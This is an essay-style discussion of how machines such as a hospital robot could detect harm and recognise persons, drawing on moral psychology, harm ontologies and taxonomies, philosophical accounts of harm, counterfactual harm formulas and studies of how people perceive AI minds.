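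In the theory, perceived harm is one of three ingredients of moral judgment, along with a broken norm and a negative feeling. A diner who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the people at the next table, but few would call him immoral, which the theory attributes to the lack of a victim. The theory also predicts that condemnation grows with perceived harm, from overspending to theft to murder. People disagree about morality largely because they see different agents, victims and damage. The American campaigner Anita Bryant opposed gay rights in the 1970s because she believed they would destroy children's souls and bring down the family, while her opponents saw no such victims.

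Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists object that people condemn acts that hurt nobody. They have asked people about acts such as a family eating a dog and incest between consenting adults, and many call these acts wrong. Haidt thinks that people who mention harm are inventing a justification after the fact. Supporters of dyadic morality reply that the researchers, not the participants, decided that these acts were harmless. Other researchers asked participants whether they saw harm in the acts, or measured their reactions before they had time to reflect, and found that they did.

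This reply is weaker than it looks, because dyadic morality says that influence runs in both directions. People condemn what seems harmful, but acts they already condemn also come to seem harmful. In a nineteenth-century health guide, Dr Kellogg condemned masturbation, claiming that its effects were more disastrous than those of plague or war. His belief in the harm may have led to his disapproval or resulted from it. Since the theory allows for both, evidence that people see harm in the acts they condemn can't show that perceiving harm comes first. Showing that would take experiments that changed the perceived harm and held everything else fixed, which is difficult with acts as strange as the ones in this debate.

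For people who build machines, the more troubling part of the theory is that condemning an act can lead people to see harm in it. A harm detector trained on people's reports of harm would therefore learn some of their moral verdicts too. If the reports came from Bryant's supporters, the detector would identify victims wherever gay couples had rights, and its builders might still think they had left moral judgment for later. The theory's concept of harm is also too narrow for a hospital robot. Its template is incomplete without an intentional agent, but the robot should notice a man slipping on a wet floor even though nobody meant him to fall.

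### From babies to machines

If later studies settle the matter in Hamlin's favour and newborns do distinguish helping from hindering, this would show that a faculty for noticing something like moral features can exist without language, instruction or a theory of value. It would not show that a machine needs the same faculty, or that engineers have to build it first because babies have it first. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom point out that all social animals benefit from knowing which of their own kind will help them and which will harm them. A baby's early preferences may serve that purpose. A delivery robot doesn't need allies, and its engineers care more about whether it notices someone in trouble than about which bystander it prefers.

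If babies turn out to have no such faculty, the sensitivity-first approach loses an encouraging precedent, but this wouldn't affect its argument that a machine can't apply a rule about injury without detecting injury. Engineers can give a machine sensors and medical knowledge that no baby has, and its ability to recognize that a pan of hot oil threatens a toddler reaching for the handle depends on what they provide.

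## How could a machine be taught to recognise harm?

Before engineers can provide any of this, they have to decide which harms a machine should look for and what signs it could use to detect them. Research on harmful technology is of limited help, since *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of articles on harm from algorithms never define it. Ariel Greenberg and the philosopher Joseph Jebari instead begin with the many words in ordinary language for particular ways of getting hurt.

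### Starting from verbs

A listener who hears "the door hurt him" learns only that something bad happened to the man. If she hears "the door crushed his hand", she also learns that something heavy or hard pressed on his hand with more force than flesh and bone can take. Jebari and Greenberg call verbs like "crush", "puncture" and "poison" thick harm verbs, because their meaning includes both the mechanics of an injury and a negative evaluation of it. The term "thick" comes from philosophy, where a thick concept is one that seems to involve both description and evaluation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Philosophers disagree about whether the two are separable.

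The analyst takes one such verb at a time and works out what must be true for it to apply. This means identifying the objects involved, their relevant properties, the mechanism that produces the injury and the surrounding conditions that make a difference. Each answer becomes a feature that the machine should track. The method combines two of Greenberg's earlier questions, how humans get injured and what is injurious to them, because analysing "puncture" identifies both a kind of wound and a kind of object. The analyst also has to include the human victim in the analysis, since crushing garlic or puncturing the film on a ready meal harms nobody.

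The finished specifications go into Greenberg's catalogue of harms, the harm ontology. The idea of getting such knowledge from ordinary words is old. In *Commonsense Metaphysics and Lexical Semantics*, Hobbs, Croft and colleagues (1987) wanted a computer to understand texts about mechanical devices and their failures, so they wrote small formal theories of force, shape, material and causality and used them to characterise the meanings of words.

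Jebari and Greenberg's analysts use a large language model to help with the analysis, but they remain in charge of it. This should save much time, because an analyst who asks what can puncture skin will get a long list in seconds. The analyst can easily remove a wrong item, such as a pillow, but will find it much harder to notice that fish bones are missing.

For now, the case for the method rests on how sensible its results look. Jebari and Greenberg's abstract describes a demonstration that analysts can carry out the method with current technology, but no test of whether the specifications are complete, whether two analysts would produce the same ones, or whether a machine that uses them notices more hazards.

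### "Puncture" from start to finish

The following analysis is an illustration, not Jebari and Greenberg's own. Someone on the hospital ward has left an uncapped needle on a bedside table. A patient who has just woken is feeling around on the table for his glasses as the delivery robot passes.

| Part of the harm | In this scene | What a camera can supply | What needs background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
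| Instrument | The needle | A thin, shiny object with no cap | That the tip is sharp, and that a used needle may carry someone else's blood |
| Surface | The patient's fingertips | A bare hand, without a glove | That a needle goes through skin easily |
| Force | His hand coming down on the tip | The hand's direction and speed | That a light touch may be enough |
| Bodily consequence | A small wound, perhaps an infection | Nothing beforehand, and perhaps some blood afterwards | How wounds and infections occur, and whether this patient is especially at risk |
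| Circumstances | He doesn't know the needle is there, and it is not part of his treatment | That he is not looking at it and no nurse is holding it | What treatment he has agreed to, and where staff should put used needles |

The camera supplies shapes, positions and movements, but the robot needs background knowledge to recognise most of the danger in them. It has to infer even that the needle is sharp, since the tip is too small to see from across the room. Much of this knowledge is the same in every hospital, so engineers can enter it once. But someone has to supply each patient's medical condition and what the patient has agreed to, and keep that information up to date.

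"Puncture" also describes an event, but the robot has to act before it happens. The analyst must therefore replace the description of the injury with one of a situation that could lead to it. That works well here because the needle, the bare hand and the movement are all present while there is still time to warn him.

Hutler and colleagues describe how a robot could use such a specification. Greenberg's harm ontology takes the form of a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. Computer vision identifies the objects in the scene and their attributes, as well as the people and their vulnerabilities, and the graph connects both sets to possible hazards. In this case, one chain runs from the needle through its sharp point to puncture, and another runs from the patient through his bare skin to puncture. Because the two chains meet, the robot infers that the needle endangers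 the patient.

If the robot rolls past without a warning, an engineer can trace its chains of inference to find the error. Perhaps the vision system misidentified the needle as a pen, or nobody had entered the fact that needles are sharp. The engineer can then correct the error and work out which other inferences it affects. This is the method's greatest strength. Hutler and colleagues want a robot's explanations to be detailed enough to guide such repairs but simple enough to follow.

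The analysis also covers objects that nobody listed. If the specification is a hard, narrow point, a snapped plastic fork meets it as well as a needle does. An intact fork meets it too, and at lunchtime the ward is full of forks in bare hands. To avoid constant false alarms, the robot has to rely on the last row of the table, which is the hardest to fill in. That row would have to cover a visitor sewing and a patient with diabetes pricking his own finger to test his blood. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot should perhaps stop a small child from swallowing a small object but leave competent adults to take their own risks. The meanings of "puncture" and "choke" don't include that distinction. They also recommend that nurses and surgical assistants help design surgical robots. People with such experience could fill in some of the circumstances that an analyst of verbs would miss.

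### Harms without a vivid verb

The method suits needles unusually well. It is less suited to a patient who can't get out of bed and has had no water since the morning. Nothing has struck, cut or burned him, and a photograph would show a man resting.

Linguistic evidence suggests that harms like this are a systematic problem for the verb method. In *Burning facts*, Martin, Rose and Nichols divide English verbs of change into thick and thin ones. They use "thick" in a different sense, for verbs such as "burn", "melt" and "break" that describe how a change comes about without implying that it is good or bad. Thin verbs such as "kill", "damage" and "destroy" give only the result. In their literal senses, thick verbs usually sound odd when the cause is an absence. "The lack of sunscreen burned Jane's skin" sounds strange, but "the lack of water killed my plants" is normal. Martin and colleagues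 explain that burning something means affecting it by heat, radiation or the like, which an absence cannot do.

A survey of 37 common verbs in a large collection of texts tested the pattern. According to *Thick vs Thin Causative Verb Data*, which records the results, 22 of the 24 thin verbs can take an absence or a quality as their subject. A few of the 13 thick verbs, including "burn", occasionally do so too.

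Martin and colleagues' result, though not about machines, matters for anyone who wants to build a catalogue of harms from verbs. Verbs that specify how harm is caused are the most useful to an engineer, but people seldom use them for harm by omission. They use verbs such as "kill" instead, which give an analyst little to extract. A catalogue drawn mostly from mechanical verbs would therefore include many blows and burns but little neglect.

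Analysing verbs can still capture some harms by omission. "My skin burned from the lack of sunscreen" is a normal sentence, so an analyst working on "burn" could list missing protection among the conditions. English also has a few verbs, like "starve", that describe harm by omission and indicate how it happens. An analysis of "starve" would include the body's need for food, the time since the last meal and the person's inability to get food unaided. To use it, the robot would need to remember the day's events and have some idea of who should have brought the person food.

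The method can handle slow exposure to something harmful if the robot has the right sensor and somebody thinks of the relevant verb. Nobody can see a noisy machine damaging a porter's hearing, but Chiatti, Motta and Daga (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics*, point out that a robot can use sound to detect noise levels that may endanger an employee's health. The robot would also need a safe limit and a record of how long the porter has been there. The verb "poison" would similarly lead an analyst to consider dose and duration.

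Humiliation is much harder to teach a robot to recognise. An analyst could list an exposed body, an onlooker and a lack of consent, and the robot would then keep the curtain closed while a nurse washes a patient. But a joke about a patient's weight may amuse him when his brother makes it and humiliate him when a stranger does. The harm depends on what people think of one another, which no list of objects and properties would cover. A robot can also become part of the relationship that makes such harm possible. Hutler and colleagues cite studies in which elderly patients grew as attached to AIBO, a robotic dog, as to real animals. A patient who loved his robot could be distressed by behaviour that he would not notice in other equipment.

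The robot's own camera may cause a loss of privacy. To protect a man whose medicine makes him bleed easily, the robot has to know about the medicine and scan faces to recognise him. Hutler and colleagues regard the trade-off between facial recognition and privacy as a political question for democratic institutions to settle. "Harm" may also not be the right word. If the robot stores footage of a patient undressing and nobody ever watches it, he may be no worse off, but many people would say the hospital had wronged him. Diberardino and colleagues distinguish harms from wrongs, and a machine that detected only harms could miss this case even if it worked perfectly.

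### A list of harms made in advance

Researchers can also try to list every type of harm directly, rather than deriving harms from verbs. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents a list called HARM66+, which has more than 66 types in eleven categories. Some categories cover harm to individual people, and the rest cover harm to everything else, including ecosystems, companies and political systems. The list is better than the verbs at covering privacy and public shaming. Medical, social and financial privacy each have their own entry, and public shaming shares one with defamation.

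The classification is much less useful for the needle on the bedside table. Nine of its types concern reputation and identity, but only four come under physical or medical harm, and one of those four is "Bodily Harm and Injury". A pricked finger, a crushed hand and a burn would all get the same code. The code also doesn't describe anything a robot could look for. Khan and Prithula define harm as any adverse effect or damage to people, groups, systems or environments, and a machine would still need to be told which effects are adverse.

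The list is a checklist for people. In one of Khan and Prithula's examples, a university wants to use AI to grade essays and place students. The usual checks concern data quality, bias and security. Staff who went through the list might also notice that students could lose control over decisions about their own education, or suffer stress from judgments they can't understand. The builders of a harm ontology could likewise use the list to check whether anything in their catalogue would detect each entry.

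To show that their choice of harms is not arbitrary, Khan and Prithula also rate how strongly each of eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism, the ethics of care and environmental ethics, condemns each category of harm. A score of 3 means direct condemnation and 0 means neutrality. Physical harm has the highest average, at 2.91, and digital harm the lowest, at 1.64. They report "strong" consensus on nine categories and "moderate" consensus on two, all statistically significant.

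The statistics add very little. Judging by the published figures, the test compared each average with zero, and none of the 121 ratings is neutral, so a significant result was almost guaranteed. Khan and Prithula also don't report that anyone else made the ratings independently. Most moral theories probably do object to injury, fraud and oppression, which is a good reason to keep those entries, but agreeing that bodily injury is bad doesn't help a robot to recognise an injury.

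Their other tests have a similar limit. They say that HARM66+ accommodates all the harms in a collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents, and that they tried it on the imagined harms in 16 major works of science fiction. In both cases, somebody had already recognised the harm and written it down, so the tests only examine whether a person can then classify it.

Omissions from such a list are easy to expose, because anyone can read it and bring up a case that doesn't fit. It is harder to settle which type a harm belongs to. Khan and Prithula designed their types to be mutually exclusive, yet fraud appears under both corporate and personal finance, and political oppression also appears twice. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) has nine broad types and allows specific harms to overlap. In tests of that taxonomy, the people classifying an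 incident could record as many harms as they found. Allowing several harms per incident suits a robot better, since knocking a patient over in front of his visitors may both injure and humiliate him.

The "meta-harms" that Khan and Prithula describe in HARM66+ would be useful to people choosing sensors. These are features of how harm develops and spreads, including long delays before any effect appears, invisibility, and growth from trivial to serious when a system repeats the same small harm across a population. A designer could mark every harm in the catalogue that has one of these features as a case where watching the scene will not be enough.

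### Learning from labelled examples

Engineers could also train a neural network to recognise harm without a catalogue. They could collect thousands of video clips from hospital wards, pay people to label the ones in which someone is getting hurt or is in danger, and train the network to predict the labels. It might learn signs that no analyst would think to write down, such as the way a man grips the bed rail just before he falls. It might even detect some cases of humiliation, if people's faces and posture show it.

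The labellers would probably pass over the thirsty patient because he looks like a man resting, and the network would then miss him too. The network may also wrongly learn that needles are harmless if every needle in the clips is in a nurse's hand and the labellers marked all those clips harmless. Hutler and colleagues have a related worry about teaching robots morality from examples of human dilemmas. A health worker may be right to challenge a patient's decision that is not fully autonomous, but a robot that learned this from cases about health workers might start challenging patients itself.

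Engineers can measure how often a classifier is wrong, which is its great advantage. They keep some labelled clips out of training, run the network on them and count the mistakes, much as researchers test current AI models. The count depends on the labels being right, but engineers learn more from it than they could from reading a catalogue. Individual mistakes are harder to fix. When the network ignores the needle on the table, an engineer has no broken link to find, only a very large number of numerical settings. She can add clips of loose needles and retrain the network, but then she has to check that it has not become worse at something else.

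A hospital might show the scene to a general-purpose AI model and ask what could hurt someone. The model might well name the needle and explain why it is dangerous. But an inspector would have no advance list of the hazards the model can recognise, and could not be sure that the model's explanation described how it reached its answer.

The verb method also relies on trained image recognition, but its labels name objects such as needles and bare hands. Two people who disagree about whether an injection harms the patient can still agree that there is a needle in the picture, so a mistake in that label is easy to settle. What counts as harm is specified in the graph instead, where people can read it and argue about it. Humiliation has no obvious object to label, so the labellers would have to judge whether the patient behind the curtain had suffered an indignity.

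## Can harm be recognised without a theory of value?

A labeller who decides that a patient has suffered an indignity makes a value judgment, but an analyst who lists "needles are sharp" in a catalogue of harms seems only to record a fact. The sensitivity-first approach puts detection before any theory of value, so it needs most harm detection to be like the analyst's work. Its detectors are supposed to be "pre-theoretical", which can mean three different things.

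On the most modest reading, the machine contains no explicit moral theory, such as the claim that pleasure is the only good. A more demanding reading is that its detections are neutral between rival theories, so a hospital run by utilitarians and one run by believers in absolute duties could install the same detector. On the most demanding reading, the detections involve no evaluation at all, and "harm" is a factual label just as "needle" is.

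A harm detector can be pre-theoretical in the modest sense that it contains no written theory of value. Greenberg's graph can link a needle to a wound without including a reason why wounds are bad, and a neural network trained on labelled clips contains no written theory either. This is a low standard, since an ordinary lift door also meets it. Builders can also put a theory into effect without writing it down. If they believed that only pain matters, they might build a machine that detects only pain, and its design would reflect their theory even if the theory appeared nowhere in its program. It is harder to say whether harm detection can be neutral or free of evaluation.

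### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about what harm is, so a neutral detector would have to give results that all of them could accept. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. On the temporal account, it harms her if it makes her worse off than she was before. Other philosophers think it harms her if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain.

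Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a case on which these accounts disagree. A boy is recovering from a long illness. His mother doesn't want him to get well, so she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is no worse off than before he took it, so on the temporal account she has not harmed him. On the counterfactual account she has, because he would have recovered fully without the drug. The bad-state account also counts this as harm if his symptoms are painful.

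The temporal account looks wrong here, but its rivals have trouble with other cases. Suppose an attacker sprays tear gas into one of a man's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. On the counterfactual account, this act did not harm the man, because he would have been even worse off without it. The bad-state account has difficulty explaining why a painless killing is a harm, because being dead is arguably not a state that is bad in itself.

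Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the temporal and bad-state accounts, so that harm is either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being. This would suit a robot rather well, because it can compare a patient's condition now with his condition an hour ago and look for signs of pain, but it can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The account has difficulty with people who miss out on something good without losing anything they had. If a clerk wrongly rejects a healthy woman's application for a better job, she may be no worse off than before and not badly off, but many people would say the clerk had harmed her.

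All these accounts also need some idea of what makes a person well or badly off. In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha argues that even the counterfactual account is not neutral on this question, though many philosophers like it partly because it appears to be. For example, the patient whom the robot filmed undressing might never find out about it. In that case, the recording has not harmed him if well-being consists only of pleasant experience, but it probably has if well-being also depends on getting what one wants, since he would have hated the idea. A detector can't label this event "harm" or "no harm" without relying on some view of well-being. It could stay neutral by reporting that the camera had recorded an undressed man who had not agreed to it, and leaving the label to someone else.

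For common injuries, the disagreement hardly matters. Johansson and Risberg remark that any account of harm worth considering gets many easy cases right, and a toddler burned by hot oil is among the easiest. The burn hurts her, leaves her worse off than she was before and than she would have been without it, and is bad for her on every plausible view of well-being. A detector limited to such cases could be close to neutral, but it would have to ignore many of the financial, emotional and reputational harms that Hutler and colleagues wanted to include.

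### Should we give up the concept?

The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks these disagreements will not go away. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes a 2012 passage in which he calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. He finds two problems with the counterfactual account especially serious. It gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have done the same damage anyway, as when a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. It also counts someone as harming a friend whenever he fails to give the friend something nice. Other accounts have their own problems, and Bradley concludes that the concept itself is at fault.

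Johansson and Risberg reply that a good analysis was available all along. In their view, to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. The tear gas does this whatever else the attacker might have done, and so does the mother's drug. A friend who gives a man very good golf clubs, when he could have given him even better ones, does not harm him. These verdicts are plausible, but Johansson and Risberg don't analyse "adversely affect" and rely on our existing grasp of it. That may be enough for a philosopher, but an engineer could not program it. The debate continues in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025).

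Bradley's advice might even help the people who build detectors. A robot can look for punctures, burns and crushed hands without a general concept of harm, and the analysis of harm verbs already uses these narrower notions. But the robot's builders would still need a way to decide which notions to include in the catalogue, and the obvious test is whether each one is a kind of harm.

### Calculating harm

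Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They start with what an agent did and what happened to the person affected. They then ask what might have happened to the same person, in the same circumstances, if the agent had taken a default action instead. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

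Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the actual outcome. The default action is *ā*, and *y\** is an outcome it might have produced. *P* is the probability that it would have produced that outcome in this case. The utility function *U* gives a number for how good each result is for the person, and the sum runs over every possible *y\**. The harm *h* is the expected amount by which the outcome under the default action would have been better. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so an action's benefits to some people can't cancel its harms to others. To find the expected harm of an action in advance, the agent averages *h* over the outcomes the action might have.

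Their main example is a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the remaining 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive.

The 20 patients who die after treatment 1 would all have died without it. Of the 20 who die after treatment 2, 10 would have recovered without it. If survival has a utility of 1, death a utility of 0 and the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 offsets this by saving 40 patients who would otherwise have died, compared with 30 for treatment 1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, although a machine that used only survival rates could not distinguish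 between the two.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering without treatment. The expected harm of treatment 2 would be zero if only patients who would have died untreated were allergic, and 0.2 if only patients who would have recovered untreated were. The survival rate would be 80 per cent in both cases, so the machine can't work out the harm from survival rates alone. It also needs a causal model of how the disease and the drugs work.

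A machine with a good model could use the formula in practice. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trial data. They found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

### Who chooses the default?

The formula does not include a theory of value, but it needs two inputs that serve much the same purpose. One is the utility function, which in the medical example depends only on survival. A patient who dreaded a treatment's side effects might rank the results differently. A hospital could use each patient's own preferences, but it would then be assuming that what is good for people depends on what they want. Beckers and colleagues mention a parent who refuses to give a child ice cream, where the parent's view of what is good for the child may be a better guide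 than the child's own.

The other input is the default action, and changing it can reverse the result even when the drugs and the patients stay the same. Suppose treatment 2 is the standard treatment, and the hospital makes it the default. Of the 20 patients in every 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived it. The expected harm of treatment 1 is now 0.16, and the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0 because it is compared with itself.

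Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and some of their choices depend on who owes what to whom. For a doctor who leaves a patient untreated against the guidelines, the default is giving treatment 1, so the doctor's inaction has an expected harm above zero. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is doing nothing, so the same inaction causes no harm. Similarly, a woman who keeps her golf clubs does not harm a man who would have liked them, but a shop assistant who withholds clubs that he has paid for does. Richens and colleagues say that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. This is true of the formula, which works with any baseline, but a robot that has to report whether someone was harmed needs a particular one.

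Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. They define an event as harming someone if it leaves her below that level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their definition of causation lets them hold some actual facts fixed when they consider the alternative. They can therefore say that the heart attack harmed the man whom the cannonball would have killed, because if he had not had the heart attack and the cannonball still had not killed him, he would have lived.

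This definition depends just as much on a choice of default. Beckers and colleagues think that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They see it as an advantage that people can express disagreements about harm as disagreements about the default. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they set the default for the two treatments at being cured, because effective treatments exist. As Richens and colleagues complain, treatment 1 then counts as harmful too, since some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2.

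The list of alternatives also matters. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Bob says there was a third, because the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both the fence and the collision. On either list, the car harmed Bob if the default is that he is uninjured. But the manufacturer can excuse the harm by saying that the only alternative was worse, and Bob can reject this excuse by pointing to the third option.

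Two cases from Richens and colleagues are even harder for a detector that makes no value judgements. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Richens and colleagues represent both cases with the same causal model and the same utilities, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and may well deny that the shooter did. To get both answers, they count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shooting, and they defend this by asking which harm is "morally relevant". So even a machine given all the causes and everybody's utilities would still need someone to specify which effects count.

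The same choice explains why Hutler and colleagues could describe a surgeon's incision in two ways. If we count only the direct effect of the cut, which is a wound, the incision looks like an acceptable harm. If we count the whole operation, or compare the cut with what a competent surgeon would have done, only a flawed incision is a harm. A robot can detect that a blade has opened someone's skin without making this choice, but judging that the patient has been harmed overall requires it. The sensitivity-first approach would therefore do better to have its detectors report injuries and dangers and leave the overall judgement to a later stage.

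### Can we separate the description from the evaluation?

Even a report of an injury may contain some evaluation, because words like "poison" express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Whether an engineer can keep the evaluation out of a detector depends on whether such concepts can be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

If the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept can be separated, the engineer can define the descriptive part and leave the evaluation for later. For example, the engineer might describe a poison as a substance that damages the body even in small amounts. A detector using this description would flag some chemotherapy drugs, and a later stage with access to the patient's treatment plan would clear them. Only the later stage would evaluate whether the drugs were good or bad for the patient.

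The philosopher John McDowell thinks that thick concepts can't generally be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. Someone who didn't understand why people value kindness could memorise every act they had called kind, but would not know how to classify a new one. Only someone who shares, or at least understands, the concern behind the word can see what the acts have in common. If McDowell is right, a purely descriptive specification of "poison" or "cruelty" will eventually misclassify a new case, and a detector would have to learn from the judgments of people who use the concept, including their evaluations.

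McDowell's opponents answer that a pattern can be complicated without being evaluative. With enough examples, an outsider could learn to predict what people will call kind without caring about kindness. They could cite a neural network that classified new cases correctly, since it presumably cares about nothing. McDowell's supporters could reply that the network had learned to imitate people's evaluations without finding a description that makes them unnecessary, though correct classification may be enough for an engineer.

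Whether harm can be recognised without a theory of value may depend on the word used to describe it. The descriptive and evaluative parts of "crush" and "puncture" seem fairly easy to separate, because people also use these words when nobody is hurt. "Humiliate" is much harder. Two people could agree on everything that was said and done at a bedside and still disagree about whether a joke humiliated the patient, because they disagree about what respect requires. Separating detection from evaluation therefore looks most promising for physical injuries.

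Even for physical injuries, an analyst has to decide which descriptions go into the catalogue. A barber's scissors cut through part of a person's body, but no analyst would list haircuts as injuries, because they don't hurt and people ask for them. Leaving them out is an evaluation, although hardly anyone would dispute it. The analyst makes it once, when designing the detector, which might then look for cut skin without evaluating anything.

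### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume held that no conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from premises that state only what is the case. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, uses this principle against machines that learn morality from experience. The data these machines collect from their surroundings are only facts, so Boyles concludes that their apparent moral judgments have no proper basis. For example, a robot that learned all the customs of a hospital could learn what the staff approve of, but not whether they ought to approve of it.

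A harm detector that only reports injuries avoids this objection, since it doesn't conclude that anyone ought to do anything. But the objection applies once the robot acts on a report. "The man by the window is in pain" does not imply "someone should help him" without a further premise, such as that pain is a reason to help.

The natural reply is that the robot doesn't have to derive this premise, because people supply it. Designers supply it when they write a rule, choose a goal or decide what belongs in the catalogue. Labellers supply it when they mark a clip as harmful, since the label records their judgment as well as what the clip shows. Boyles could answer that "the labellers called this harmful" is itself just a fact about the labellers. That is true, but the engineers who train the machine to follow those labels have already decided that the labels are worth following.

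This reply doesn't show that the supplied values are right. Boyles also asks why a machine should follow Confucian ethics rather than utilitarianism, and the fact that its designers chose one does not justify the choice. But people face the same question. A child learns what kindness is from what her parents do and praise, and we don't usually think this makes all her later moral judgments baseless. Boyles's argument is strong against the hope that a machine could work out morality by observation alone, but much weaker against a machine that is only meant to take people's moral considerations into account.

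Values that people supply through feedback may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Suppose reviewers notice that treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived, so they train a medical system with an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2. The system then chooses treatment 1. Later, the disease changes in a way that swaps the effects of the two drugs. The penalty still applies to treatment 2, so the system keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now the more harmful drug, even if it is retrained on new patients with the same scoring. The reviewers wanted to prevent deaths caused by the drug, but their penalty depends only on which drug a patient took before dying. Richens and colleagues prove that, under modest assumptions, any scoring method based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful choices after some change in how actions lead to outcomes.

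People also have to supply a view about who matters. Boyles argues that a machine left to decide for itself which beings deserve moral consideration could not do so from facts about them alone. A harm detector depends on an answer from the start. A hard point going through soft tissue is a puncture whether the tissue belongs to a child, a live pig or a corpse, so the description of the injury does not determine which of them the robot should protect.

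## How could a machine recognise persons?

An engineer who sets out to build a "person detector" could aim at three different things. The detector could look for a human body, for a mind that can suffer, or for a being with the especially strong moral status that we usually give to humans. In most scenes it makes no difference, because anyone who finds the nurse's body has also found a mind and a person. But a hospital contains plenty of cases where the three come apart:

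| | Human body | Mind that can suffer | Moral status of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor's guide dog | No | Yes | Most people would say no |
| The training mannequin | Only the shape of one | No | No |
| A patient in a deep coma | Yes | Perhaps not at present | Most people would say yes |
| A conversational AI on a bedside tablet | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Moral-scene assessment mainly needs the second target, a mind that can suffer, but its later steps also need the other two. The harms that Greenberg wants the robot to consider for each entity depend on the entity's body, because a bar of chocolate can poison the dog but not the nurse. The right way to interact with an entity depends partly on its moral status. For example, a robot may stop a dog from licking its stitches even if the dog resists, but a competent adult can refuse the robot's help.

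If a patient in a coma can't feel anything, a detector for minds that can suffer will exclude her, and the robot might handle her bed as it handles the mannequin's. The hospital would still want the robot to protect her. The simplest remedy is to count every living human as a person, regardless of the detector's result.

### How people see minds

People can't observe other minds directly, but they attribute minds to things all the time, which psychologists call mind perception. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2007 survey in which Heather Gray and her colleagues showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about each one's mental abilities. The answers differed on two dimensions. One was agency, which means being able to make plans and carry them out, and the other was experience,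 which means having sensations and feelings. People rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but rated its capacity for experience about the same as a dead person's.

People tend to hold an entity responsible if they think it has agency, and to think it deserves protection if they think it has experience. To work out whom it could hurt, a robot therefore mainly needs information about which entities have experience.

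Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AIs and 12 other entities, ranging from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw half of the entities, with a picture and two sentences about each, and rated them from 0 to 100. The AIs scored very low for experience. The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner scored 4.9, and ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock. The highest-rated AI was Jennie, a robotic puppy, at 16.9, still far below an ant. On questions about how wrong it would be to harm an entity and how much moral concern it deserved, the AIs scored between 18 and 36, again all below the ant.

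People rated the AIs higher on agency. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored 39.4, which was not reliably different from a human toddler's score. People were also fairly willing to hold AIs responsible, and held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible as a chimpanzee. The similar scores for Cicero and the toddler are a problem for detecting persons by their ability to plan and control themselves, because a toddler needs much more protection than a board-game program does.

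People gave these ratings after reading two sentences, and their beliefs may change once they have used a system. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after seeing three of its replies. The ratings are also not evidence of whether any of these systems has a mind.

In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis tested 11 cues that people might rely on. They varied all 11 features at random across imaginary artificial entities and asked 1,163 participants how wrong it would be to harm them. The researchers chose features that an observer could detect, such as expressing emotions rather than having them. All 11 affected how wrong participants considered the harm. Expressing emotions and making moral judgments mattered most, followed by recognising other people's emotions, cooperating with humans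 and having a human-like body.

An engineer could build detectors for several of these cues, but the cues are a poor guide to who can suffer. A company can cheaply make a toy puppy with a sad face. A paralysed patient who is fully conscious may show no emotion, cooperate with nobody and say nothing about right and wrong.

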